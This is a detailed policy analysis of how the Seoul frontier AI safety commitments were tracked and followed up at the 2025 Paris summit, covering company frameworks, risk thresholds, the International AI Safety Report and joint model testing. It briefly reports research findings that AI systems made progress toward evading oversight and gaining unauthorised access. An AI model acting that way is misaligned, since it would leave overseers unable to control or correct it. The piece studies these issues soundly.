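Ten of the original sixteen companies had therefore produced a framework of some kind, as had two of the four late joiners. The British government had announced all four by updating its web page on 7 February, and its technology ministry did not answer MLex's request for comment. MiniMax and 01.ai thus joined three days before the deadline and missed it. A finished framework was evidently not a condition of joining. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the number of companies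 with a framework was still twelve that December.

OpenAI also wrote something close to a progress report, a statement for the Paris summit explaining how it was meeting the Seoul commitments. It said it published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each new frontier system it deployed. It promised an updated framework with refined thresholds later in the year. A stocktake could have included a similar statement from every signatory.

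The most awkward absence was Mistral, from the host country, which had published no framework when the summit opened. Wildeford was even more concerned that nobody seemed to care. He concluded that voluntary commitments work only if people are willing to shame companies into keeping them.

### Private scorekeepers

With no official record, outsiders kept their own. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories that have published a framework for managing severe AI risks. Deciding what counted took some judgement. METR did not count IBM's summary of its existing AI governance practices as a framework, and it mentioned Samsung's safety framework for on-device AI separately. The list does not grade the frameworks, and METR warns that including a document does not mean endorsing its substance, so a company could appear among the twelve with a very weak framework.

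The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, graded each company's policy in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, both as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. The results appeared on 19 February in a press release, the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Six received an F, and the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete thresholds at every company, but credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and deceptive AI.

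The Midas Project counted ten failures among the sixteen companies, while METR's lists show that ten had delivered, because the two organisations counted different things. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the tracker found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had met them in part and six had fallen short. The Midas Project counts the four partial cases as failures, but they are probably among the ten companies with a framework in METR's lists, along with the six that fully met the commitments.

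The grades are harder to interpret than the counts. If six companies met every component and none earned an A, the grades must also reflect The Midas Project's opinion of what a good framework contains. That opinion is useful to know, but a reader who sees only Anthropic's "B-" cannot tell whether the company broke a promise or kept one that the graders thought too weak. The tracker's maker asked people to treat the grades as one opinionated view and not to take them too seriously. The Midas Project also campaigns for stricter conduct by AI companies, so a company with a poor grade has an easy excuse to ignore it.

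The tracker, made by a small advocacy group, still became the closest thing to an official result. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, relied on it to describe how far the companies had kept the promises that two governments had announced.

Wang, Huang and colleagues used a more formal method in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scoring sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric for eight promises that AI companies had made to the American government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, but the average was 52%, and only 17% for the security of model weights. That low score may partly reflect secrecy, since a company with excellent security would score the same as a company with none if neither described its measures publicly. Under paragraph VII of the Seoul text, a reviewer with government access could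 have asked for such details, which METR and The Midas Project could not see.

Official reporting did begin in Paris, but for a voluntary code of conduct separate from the Seoul commitments. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, had drawn up the code for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima AI Process. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, the code encourages 11 actions, such as identifying risks, reporting publicly and authenticating content, and the OECD developed a reporting framework for it. The OECD launched the framework on 7 February, the day that the four extra companies joined the Seoul commitments. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google all backed the framework.

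A company can file an OECD report on its work under the G7 code without stating the point at which a model would become too dangerous to release, which is the core of the Seoul promise. Even so, the tool weakens the excuse that official reporting was impractical, because five of the largest Seoul signatories agreed to report to an intergovernmental body in the same week when nobody asked them to report on their Seoul commitments.

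### Eight questions for one company

Two officials could have carried out a minimal stocktake without inspectors by sending each signatory one question for each numbered paragraph of the Seoul text, as it appears in AGORA, and publishing the replies. The original sixteen companies would have given 128 answers in total.

| Paragraph | Question to the company | A sufficient answer |
|---|---|---|
| I | When did you last assess a model for severe risks, and did outsiders contribute? | The model's name, the date and the testers |
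| II | At what point would a risk be intolerable, how did you decide, and how close is your newest model? | A threshold that someone could check, with reasons and an example |
| III | Which safeguards keep the risk below that point? | The measures for each threshold, including security for unreleased weights |
| IV | What happens if a model reaches it? | A written procedure, including when you would stop |
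| V | How are you improving your tests and safeguards? | Changes since the last version |
| VI | Who is responsible for all this? | Named roles, with staff and money |
| VII | What have you withheld from the public, and who has seen it? | The subject, the reason and the recipient |
| VIII | Who outside the company checks the framework and whether you follow it? | The outsiders and their role, or "nobody" |

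A company with a framework could have answered most of the questions by citing pages from it. The interesting answers would have concerned conditions that the Seoul text does not contain. In its framework, for example, Meta promises security measures as far as they are technically feasible and "commercially practicable". An official could have asked what Meta would do if adequate security were feasible but too expensive. Under Google DeepMind's framework, adoption of some protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Paragraph IV has no such exception, so an official could have asked Google whether it would still hold back a dangerous model if a rival released one.

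Comparing the replies would also have shown how much the frameworks differed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes differences in how often companies run tests and in how much safety margin they leave between the tests and the thresholds. Some frameworks provide for deleting a model's weights, others only for pausing development. These are large differences in what a company would do, and they are easy to miss in twelve documents with different formats and vocabularies.

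Mistral may have tested its models and had internal rules, but without a framework it had no published threshold under paragraph II, no matching safeguards under III and no stopping procedure under IV. It could have replied that it did not yet build frontier models, the only ones the Seoul text covers. IBM, Samsung and Inflection could have tried the same defence.

A company could arguably have answered that it had no frontier models and so had nothing to demonstrate, since the promise was to demonstrate responsible handling of such models. But all sixteen companies committed to publishing a framework by the Paris summit, with no exception for those that were behind. A company without frontier models could also have published a short document explaining which results would bring it within the definition and what it would do then. METR has written a sample framework for developers in this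 position.

Under the Seoul commitments, a signatory whose approach changed was to say so in public updates and give its reasons, which suggests what a late company should have done. A review could simply have had Mistral state either that it would publish its safety framework by a certain date or that it considered itself exempt. Journalists, customers and the French government could then have held it to that statement.

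Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai faced no visible consequences in Paris for failing to produce a safety framework. They were as welcome at the summit as companies that had spent months on one. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, still placed Mistral last on safety.

A questionnaire of this kind could have shown that a company had set a threshold, but not that the threshold was low enough. It would have measured whether companies kept their commitments, which is much easier to measure than safety.

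### Was publication enough?

Defenders of the Seoul approach can argue that publishing the frameworks itself makes companies accountable, so diplomats don't need to present a stocktake. Once a framework is public, researchers can compare it with others, journalists can quote it and employees can point to it when their company departs from it. Garfinkel made a similar case at the time of the Seoul summit.

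The results support this argument. The number of companies with a framework rose from three to twelve in under a year, and the twelve included the developers of most of the models that caused concern. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that more than half of the companies with frameworks had announced them in 2025. Scrutiny also followed, through METR's comparison, The Midas Project's grades and the assessment of all twelve documents by Stelling and colleagues. This work would not have been possible if the companies had only given private assurances.

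An official review could also have done harm. Governments might have praised every company that submitted a document, which would have given weak frameworks official approval. France would have had to judge Mistral in front of its rivals. Some companies might never have signed if they had expected an examination. GovAI's worry about losing participants was reasonable, since the United States, where most of the large developers were based, had changed presidents three weeks earlier.

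These objections apply mainly to grading. A list of which companies had published, with no opinion on quality, would have carried little of that risk, and METR kept such a list on a single web page. The timing of the new frameworks is also a reason for more follow-up. Several companies published just before the summit, presumably because they wanted something to show by then, and that pressure fades if nobody checks once the date has passed.

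Publication relies on public attention, so it put the least pressure on the companies that most needed it. Large developers that had many customers and critics and employed safety researchers had reasons to publish anyway, and three had done so before Seoul. The companies that had not published were mostly smaller or less closely watched. Publication also didn't settle what the frameworks should say. According to the same November update, many frameworks do not explicitly connect a model's capabilities to the real-world harm they might cause. Wildeford was pleased that the companies had kept their word on publishing, but he thought most frameworks lacked clear thresholds and a plan for responding when a model crossed one. He argued that governments should tell companies what they want from the commitments and press them to do more, and that the Paris summit had not attempted this.

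The frameworks are public, so anyone can see how they have changed. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine successive versions of Anthropic's since September 2023. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July 2026 expert reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause at danger thresholds.

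## Risk thresholds, the International AI Safety Report and the safety institutes at Paris

Governments had also left Seoul with work to finish before the Paris summit. Ministers wanted proposals on risk thresholds, were waiting for the full scientific report from Bengio's group, and planned for their AI safety institutes to test models together. The thresholds mattered most to the company frameworks, because outsiders could have compared each company's limits with those agreed between governments.

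### Proposals on severe risk

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 states and the EU planned shared thresholds and named two dangers, AI that helps with chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight. They accepted that they needed more data on some risks, but also saw a need for "proactive measures".

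The UK Government's press release on the agreement made the ministers' plan sound firmer than it was. In it, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The ministers' text stated only an ambition to develop proposals for consideration. Perrigo (2025), in *AI regulation takes backseat Paris summit*, a report for TIME, wrote that governments and companies had agreed in Seoul to define red lines for AI in Paris, and that Paris "went the other way". This description of the Seoul agreement is closer to the press release than to the ministers' text.

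There is little evidence that the 27 states met even the weaker standard. No public account of the summit mentions a proposal from any of them, whether for a numerical threshold, a test or wording. Officials may have exchanged drafts privately without publishing them.

The most substantial follow-up came from the OECD, which gathered opinions on thresholds. Its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* had a deadline of 10 September 2024 and drew 45 participants. At about the same time, researchers surveyed the OECD's network of AI experts, with 166 participants. They presented preliminary results to an OECD expert group in November, according to the meeting summary (OECD, 2025). One point of consensus was that many kinds of organisation should help to set thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) presented the full results in August 2025, six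 months after the summit. It reported that it was still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate and how they should be set.

In Paris, nearly nine months after Seoul, the OECD and the UK's institute ran a session on thresholds at a satellite conference, outside the leaders' programme. People from the nuclear and aviation industries joined Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and others. The OECD's summary of the discussion, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warns that there are still no universally accepted definitions for the different types of threshold.

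### How much help is "meaningful"?

Biological weapons show why even determined governments would have found it hard to set thresholds. The ministers were worried about a model that could "meaningfully assist" someone outside a government in developing, producing, acquiring or using such a weapon. To turn that phrase into a threshold, they would have had to decide who is getting the help, at which step, and what to compare it with. A model that saves a trained virologist a week of reading is a different problem from one that lets a beginner do something they couldn't do without it.

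The evidence available that winter was mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a general-purpose AI system sometimes did better than human experts with internet access at producing plans for biological weapons. One AI company had raised its assessment of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". But the report also found that real attempts to make such weapons still required substantial further resources and expertise. The system had sometimes crossed a threshold defined as writing a better plan than an expert's, but a test of written plans cannot show whether it had crossed one defined as a beginner's success in a laboratory.

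A threshold could instead limit the risk itself, as safety rules in aviation often do. Suppose governments agreed that no model should add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty biological attack. Suppose also that 50 people a year would seriously attempt one with the model's help, and that the model raises each person's chance of success from one in a million to ten in a million. The added risk is 50 times nine in a million, or 4.5 in 10,000, which is more than four times the limit. With 5 such people instead of 50, the added risk is 0.45 in 10,000, and the same model is within the limit.

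These figures are invented, and real ones would also be hard to base on evidence. Aviation regulators can estimate failure rates from millions of flights, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks, and collecting it would require many attacks to occur. Much of the relevant research is also classified, according to the safety report, so the governments that know most may be unable to show their evidence to the other signatories or the public.

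The OECD consulted on a simpler option, thresholds based on computing power. Officials can measure the computation used to train a model far more easily than they can measure how useful the model would be to a terrorist. But training computation is a rough guide to danger, and it was becoming less reliable. By late 2024 developers were improving results by letting a trained model use more computation on each problem, which a threshold based on training computation would miss.

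All this explains why ministers didn't agree on a number, but not why they made no proposal. Companies were writing their own thresholds for the same deadline, and the Centre for Future Generations had suggested that governments begin with interim thresholds stated in words. Ministers could have met their modest ambition by proposing a common test of how much a model helps beginners and leaving the threshold for later.

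### The scientific report

The International AI Safety Report lists sensible risk thresholds among the questions on which researchers broadly agreed that progress would help. The UK government published it on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the summit opened. Bengio chaired the report, which had 96 contributors and ran to 298 pages. The experts had full discretion over the content and recommended no policies. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, whose members included an official from the US Department of Commerce, a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and France's national AI coordinator.

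The International AI Safety Report also covered deliberate misuse outside biology. Researchers had recently built AI systems that could find and exploit some software vulnerabilities on their own. With human help, such systems had discovered a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The report found it unclear whether these capabilities would favour attackers or defenders. It described scams and fake intimate images as well-established harms, but found only limited evidence about how common or effective AI-driven manipulation of public opinion was.

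Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. The report found broad consensus that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. Experts disagreed sharply about the next several years. Some thought the scenario implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm would be so great. Researchers had observed modest progress in capabilities it would probably require, including programming, gaining unauthorised access to computer systems and finding ways to evade oversight. Bouverot's remark that there was no evidence of the risk is consistent with the consensus about existing systems but omits this progress.

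The report calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, it may be too late to prepare. The report's own timetable gave an example. The experts finished writing on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published, OpenAI announced early results from a new model, o3, which beat all previous models on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was finished. Until recently, he had thought one of the results, a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, was out of reach.

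Bengio presented the report at the École normale supérieure on Thursday 6 February, the first day of the summit week. According to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun, he called for heavier international regulation and said, "Without government intervention, I don't know how we're going to get through this". He also said he was terrified that humanity could disappear within ten years. These were his own views, and the report itself is mostly a cautious survey of what researchers did and did not know.

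### Published on time, then what?

According to the British government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the report "was presented at the AI Action Summit". Wildeford complained that the summit "pushed the Report into one of many side events and ignored it completely". Both descriptions can be true, because the summit week included scientific events as well as the leaders' meeting. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, similarly argued in Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* that the summit should at least have addressed the report's security concerns. The leaders' final statement did not mention the report.

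In Seoul, ministers had said they looked forward to the report's publication and resolved to support future ones, but they had not promised to respond to its findings, so no government broke a promise by this silence. France had raised expectations, however, and judged against those, the critics had a point. The French AI minister, Clara Chappaz, and her British counterpart, Peter Kyle, had said in a joint foreword that the report laid "the foundation for important discussions" at the summit.

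The way the experts produced the report made it easy to set aside. According to The Sun, they designed it to match the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But governments approve the summary of an IPCC report line by line, so their delegates have to read and debate it. Because Bengio's group wanted independence, no government had to take a position on anything in its report. The report also contained no recommendations for leaders to accept or reject. Leaders could still have chosen one of the open questions, such as thresholds, and asked somebody to bring an answer to the next summit.

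Britain agreed with the participating countries to continue providing the report's secretariat until it had a permanent host, and Bengio stayed on as chair. These arrangements led to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### What the institutes tested

The safety institutes had more results to present in Paris than the ministers did. Their network had already run a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B when it first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes the trial as a proof of concept concerned more with methods than with safety results. According to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, the trial showed that minor differences in method could change the results, and the network planned broader tests before the Paris summit.

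In Paris, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) released the results of the next exercise in a document dated 11 and 12 February. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, which had two parts. The first tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The institutes translated questions from existing tests into ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili, and gave them to two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The questions covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and human speakers of each language checked the grades.

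The automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, with some exceptions in areas such as privacy. But the human reviewers found errors in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A government that relied on automated grading alone could therefore have misjudged how safe a model was for its citizens. The reviewers also disagreed about how to apply the grading rules, even within one language. The evidence is limited because the institutes ran each test only once per language for the reported results, and some languages had few reviewers.

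The second part, which the UK led, measured how well Mistral Large could carry out cybersecurity tasks. The UK's institute ran 40 tasks ten times in each of English and Korean (800 attempts) and 13,000 questions from a French test ten times each (130,000 attempts). Everyone used the same British software and agreed in advance on the instructions to the model, which made the results quicker to review than in November.

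Both models had openly available weights, so the institutes could run them without the companies' help. Mistral had published no safety framework, yet the week's main intergovernmental test used its model.

The exercise made real progress on the ministers' plans. They had wanted institutes to share evaluation datasets and take account of linguistic diversity, and France contributed a dataset while the network worked in ten languages. They had also wanted common guidelines for safety testing, but the exercise produced only lessons that might inform them. It did not test either of the dangers named in Seoul, and the network warned against using the results to judge whether a model was safe or fit for release.

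The network also faced problems in the United States, whose institute was its first chair. The institute's founding director resigned soon after the change of president. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, found that $3.8 million of the $11 million that the United States had committed to the network was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the new administration had largely dismantled. The network's work still continued, with a third joint test in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

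### New institutes in France and China

France, India and China all presented new bodies around the time of the summit. Wildeford noted that India's was mainly a joint programme between existing organisations. France had belonged to the network since November but had no institute until it launched INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, on 31 January 2025. According to LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory and one of INESIA's four members, the institute's missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, secure advanced models and support regulation. The other members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and a government unit for digital regulation.

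China's equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), made its public debut on 11 February at an official side event. China was not among the network's ten founding members. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) could not establish whether organisers had excluded China or China had been slow to set up an institute.

| Body | Structure | Main role | Resources |
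|---|---|---|---|
| INESIA (France) | Four existing public bodies, led by the defence and security secretariat and the enterprise directorate | Evaluation, security and support for regulation | No new resources, according to Wildeford; LNE mentions support from the France 2030 investment plan |
| CnAISDA (China) | Eight existing universities and research institutions | Representing China abroad and advising its government | No apparent staff or budget of its own |
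| UK institute | A new government organisation | Testing models and research | £50 million a year and more than 100 staff |

INESIA, the French body, drew on substantial expertise. LNE alone had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. But Singer and colleagues noted that France's announcement of INESIA did not discuss the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA put catastrophic risk near the centre of its agenda, and its leading figures include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who has warned that AI could eliminate humanity. CnAISDA showed few signs of testing models itself, although several of its members do.

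At its launch, CnAISDA circulated a text calling on scientists and governments to agree on red lines and to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. This came closer than anything from the 27 states to taking up the work on thresholds left unfinished at Seoul, even though China had not signed the ministers' statement. The English wording may overstate the proposal, because the Chinese version of the sentence calls for early warnings about such systems but has no word for thresholds. CnAISDA's name also differs between the languages, with safety before development in English and after it in Chinese.

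Singer and colleagues thought that Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions. CnAISDA could still be useful, because it gave foreign institutes a contact in China. They also noted that seventeen Chinese companies had signed a domestic version of the Seoul commitments, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, which had not signed the original.

### The governance working group

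The working group on global governance was the part of the official summit most likely to consider how governments and companies should follow up the Seoul promises. Over seven months it brought together 29 states, 7 technology companies, 6 international organisations and 10 civil society groups. Its co-chairs were Abhishek Singh, an official at India's technology ministry, and Henri Verdier, the French envoy for the track. They summarised the results in a joint text, *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

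Safety frameworks appear once, in a list of what the group set out to map, alongside technical standards and ethics guidelines, but not in its conclusions. The conclusions list five broad principles, including "robustness, security and safety", and add newer concerns such as linguistic diversity and market structure. The group discussed how to make different countries' standards and policies work together, but reached no conclusion.

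The group also compiled a review of existing governance initiatives from self-reports by the organisations running them. The rapporteurs decided not to publish it because they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify" these reports. Their caution is understandable, but they could have published the entries labelled as unverified. Since the group felt unable to publish unverified statements from international organisations, it probably would not have judged companies such as Google or Mistral in a stocktake of the company frameworks.

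By the end of the summit, the safety report was the only one of the three government items delivered in full. The institutes had produced a useful joint test but no common guidelines, and the threshold proposals had lapsed.

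## The drafting and wording of the Paris statement

Leaders could still have included the work on thresholds in the text they issued at the end of the summit, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 11 February. It has 799 words by the columnist Parmy Olson's count, and seven of them deal with the promises that companies had made at the earlier summits.

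### From draft to final text

The European Union's member governments had to approve the Paris statement before the European Commission could endorse it for the EU. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), on 2 December 2024 they authorised the Commission to negotiate, and their officials discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) reported that the Biden administration contributed to the draft, so some of the work took place before Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January.

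The leaked draft is dated 30 January. Transformer, a newsletter that covers AI policy, received it from several sources and printed it in full in *Leaked* the week before the summit. Diplomats usually put wording they have not agreed on in brackets and leave it for leaders to settle, according to Worldcrunch's analysis of the summit. The leaked draft has no brackets, and its only gap is the number of participating countries, which appears as "XX".

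The Commission sent member governments a final version on 4 February, revised to reflect their comments. They began voting the next day, and all had approved it by 19:09 on 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Italy added a reservation that it would decide later whether to join the statement's main project, a platform for public-interest AI, because too few details were available.

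The Council of the EU's copy of the statement (2025) differs from the leaked draft only by one footnote, which limits the text to civilian uses of AI, and one sentence. In the leaked draft, the signatories took note of discussions in international forums on AI governance, while in the EU's version they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". This probably referred to the governance working group's unpublished review of existing initiatives. The final text returned to the leaked draft's wording of that sentence, so the EU's governments appear to have approved a slightly different statement from the one that leaders issued.

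Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* called the final text identical to the leaked draft, which is very nearly true. The Élysée filled in the number of countries and added three footnotes and a list of signatories that included Estonia twice. The draft's mistakes remained, including the phrase "though the creation of network of Observatories" in the passage on learning about AI's effect on jobs.

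### What Washington reportedly wanted

According to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for RUSI, The Times reported on 10 February that the United States had set three conditions for the text. The text was not to mention existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), the environmental impact of AI, or the United Nations.

Other reports support two of these conditions, at least broadly. The next day, The Times reported in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* that the US had pushed to remove wording about "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI and about international frameworks. An official from a signatory country who was at the talks told the Financial Times, for *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* relayed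 a Politico report that also singled out the words "sustainable" and "inclusive".

The only source for the condition about existential risk is the first Times report, and the newspaper's article of 11 February does not repeat it. The US gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign, according to a Guardian report in the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

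If the US did set these conditions, France rejected two of them. The final text refers twice to the UN General Assembly and twice to UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. It also makes sustainable AI a priority and welcomes a new observatory to study AI's energy use.

Both the final text and the draft of 30 January omit existential risk, but the available evidence cannot show whether American pressure was the cause. Comparing the drafts that EU officials discussed on 14 January, before Trump took office, and on 21 January, the day after his inauguration, might settle the question. If the earlier draft did not mention existential risk either, the new administration had nothing to remove. The French organisers had their own reasons for leaving it out, given Bouverot's doubts about the risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, wrote that the American delegation had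 demanded the omissions that critics complained about. That may be right, but one newspaper report is weak support for the claim.

The condition might also have changed less than it seems to. The phrase "existential risk" does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which refer to "catastrophic" harm and "severe" risks. If the Americans objected only to the phrase, the drafters could have repeated everything governments had agreed at the earlier summits.

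### Six priorities and three actions

The statement lists six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to narrow the gap between countries
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation, without too much market power in a few hands
- good effects on jobs
- sustainability
- international coordination of AI governance

Safety enters this list as one of seven adjectives, with no definition.

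The statement then lists three actions. The first is the public-interest platform, which is to support work on data, computing power, audits and training. A footnote names nine founding members, including France, India, Germany and Kenya. This list differs slightly from the countries behind Current AI, because it includes India but not Switzerland. The second action is a discussion of AI and energy, which had already taken place and had led to the observatory run with the International Energy Agency. The third is the network of observatories on jobs. None of these actions is about severe risks, although the platform's work on audits might eventually be relevant to them.

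Most of the statement describes what the signatories had already done or needs they recognised. Only one sentence begins with "We will". In it, they promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The word "risks" appears only in this sentence.

That promise closes a short paragraph on "Trust and Safety". In the technology industry, the phrase usually refers to keeping abuse and harmful content off online platforms. One project announced in Paris, Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), was for this kind of work. Axios reported that ROOST had raised $27 million for its first four years, with OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox among its founding partners. The paragraph mentions "AI safety" in the sense used at Bletchley only in its praise for the previous summits.

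The signatories were firmer about the United Nations. They "reaffirmed their commitment" to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which the General Assembly had already backed. Although they supported this new panel, they did not mention the International AI Safety Report, published thirteen days earlier.

### "We note the voluntary commitments"

The Paris statement covers earlier commitments in half a sentence. Its signatories "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits in advancing cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there".

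Diplomats choose such verbs with care, because they show how far a government is willing to stand behind something.

- To note something is to record that it exists.
- To commend is to praise work that someone has done.
- To welcome is to express approval.
- To reaffirm is to repeat a promise of one's own.
- To commit is to make a new promise.

The UN General Assembly has an official definition of "note", the weakest of these verbs. *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001) defines both as "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval". The Assembly adopted this wording on 7 September 2001, according to the UN's record of the decision. The definition does not apply to the Paris summit, which was not a UN meeting, but many of the foreign ministries involved also negotiate UN resolutions and would have known that "note" was the least supportive word available.

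The record from Seoul does not support the view that governments downgraded the company commitments in Paris. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments" on the day the companies made them, but "welcome" their own agreement on safety science in the next paragraph. Governments had kept this distance from the start, perhaps because they did not want to vouch for what companies would do. They also could not have reaffirmed the commitments, since only the companies had made them.

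In Seoul, leaders recognised "the particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, then immediately noted the commitments. The Paris statement also notes commitments, but it assigns these companies no responsibility. It does not name the commitments either, so its wording could equally refer to the agreement on government testing that four developers had made at Bletchley.

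In May 2024 the companies had made their promise only a few hours earlier, and leaders could do little except note it. By the time leaders met in Paris, the deadline had arrived, and some companies had met it while others had not. Leaders could have addressed this in one sentence that created no legal obligation, such as "We welcome the frameworks published so far, ask the remaining companies to publish theirs by July, and will review them all at the next summit."

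The neutral verb "note" made the statement easier to sign. Of the 58 states on the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), 37 had not signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement in their own name, although the EU had signed it and many of the 37 are EU members. A government with no part in the Seoul agreements had little reason to endorse promises by American, Korean and Emirati companies. This is a weaker explanation for the lack of follow-up, because asking companies for their late frameworks would have required nothing of those governments.

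### Beside the Bletchley and Seoul texts

The change is easier to see by comparing the Paris statement with the texts governments agreed at the two earlier summits, the Bletchley Declaration and the ministers' statement from the AI Seoul Summit.

| | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Paris statement, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", with special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | None; the only risks are to information integrity |
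| Thresholds | None, but plans for risk-based policies, evaluation metrics and safety tests | A plan to identify them, with the ambition of proposals before Paris | None |
| Company duties | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing; encouragement to be open about plans for managing risks | The "particular responsibility of developers" for safety, reaffirmed | None; signatories note earlier voluntary commitments |
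| Next steps on safety | Shared evidence, national policies, a research network and another meeting in 2024 | Proposals on thresholds, shared test data, testing guidelines and further scientific reports | Continued work on information integrity and transparency |

Governments gave a general warning at Bletchley, then named two specific dangers at Seoul and set a date for proposing thresholds. The Paris statement does not continue this work. It neither mentions nor cancels the plan for thresholds, although its signatories praised the Seoul summit, where ministers had made that plan.

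The footnote about civilian uses cannot explain the gap, because a terrorist who asks a commercial chatbot for help with a biological weapon is misusing a civilian product.

The Paris text is also vague about where any follow-up would happen. Its signatories intended to "follow up on our commitments" at four events: a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on ethics, the World AI Conference in China and the UN's AI for Good summit. None of these belonged to the series that began at Bletchley. The Élysée announced on 11 February that India would host the next summit in that series (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*), but the statement does not mention the Indian summit.

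### Critics of the text

Most of the experts who commented on the leaked draft were scathing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Transformer that the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Another expert, who asked for anonymity, wanted governments to say they would prepare for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), which companies might be able to build within a few years.

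Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, complained to Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete about technical research or government testing of AI systems. His criticism is hard to dispute, since the leaders' statement does not even mention the network of safety institutes. The leaders could easily have welcomed the network's new test results.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected that the declaration had no tools to ensure that technology companies are "held accountable for harms", according to UKTN (2025). Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, was the most positive of the people Transformer quoted. He called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the public-interest platform "promising", but he too wanted stronger international work against systemic risks.

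The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because it found the text extremely vague and unambitious, CSIS reported. Bradley thought that Britain should consider refusing if the United States did. One problem with this tactic is that a list of non-signatories does not show whether a government wanted more on safety or disliked the word "inclusive". In May 2025 Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The institute's own appeal to countries not to sign may have contributed to that misimpression.

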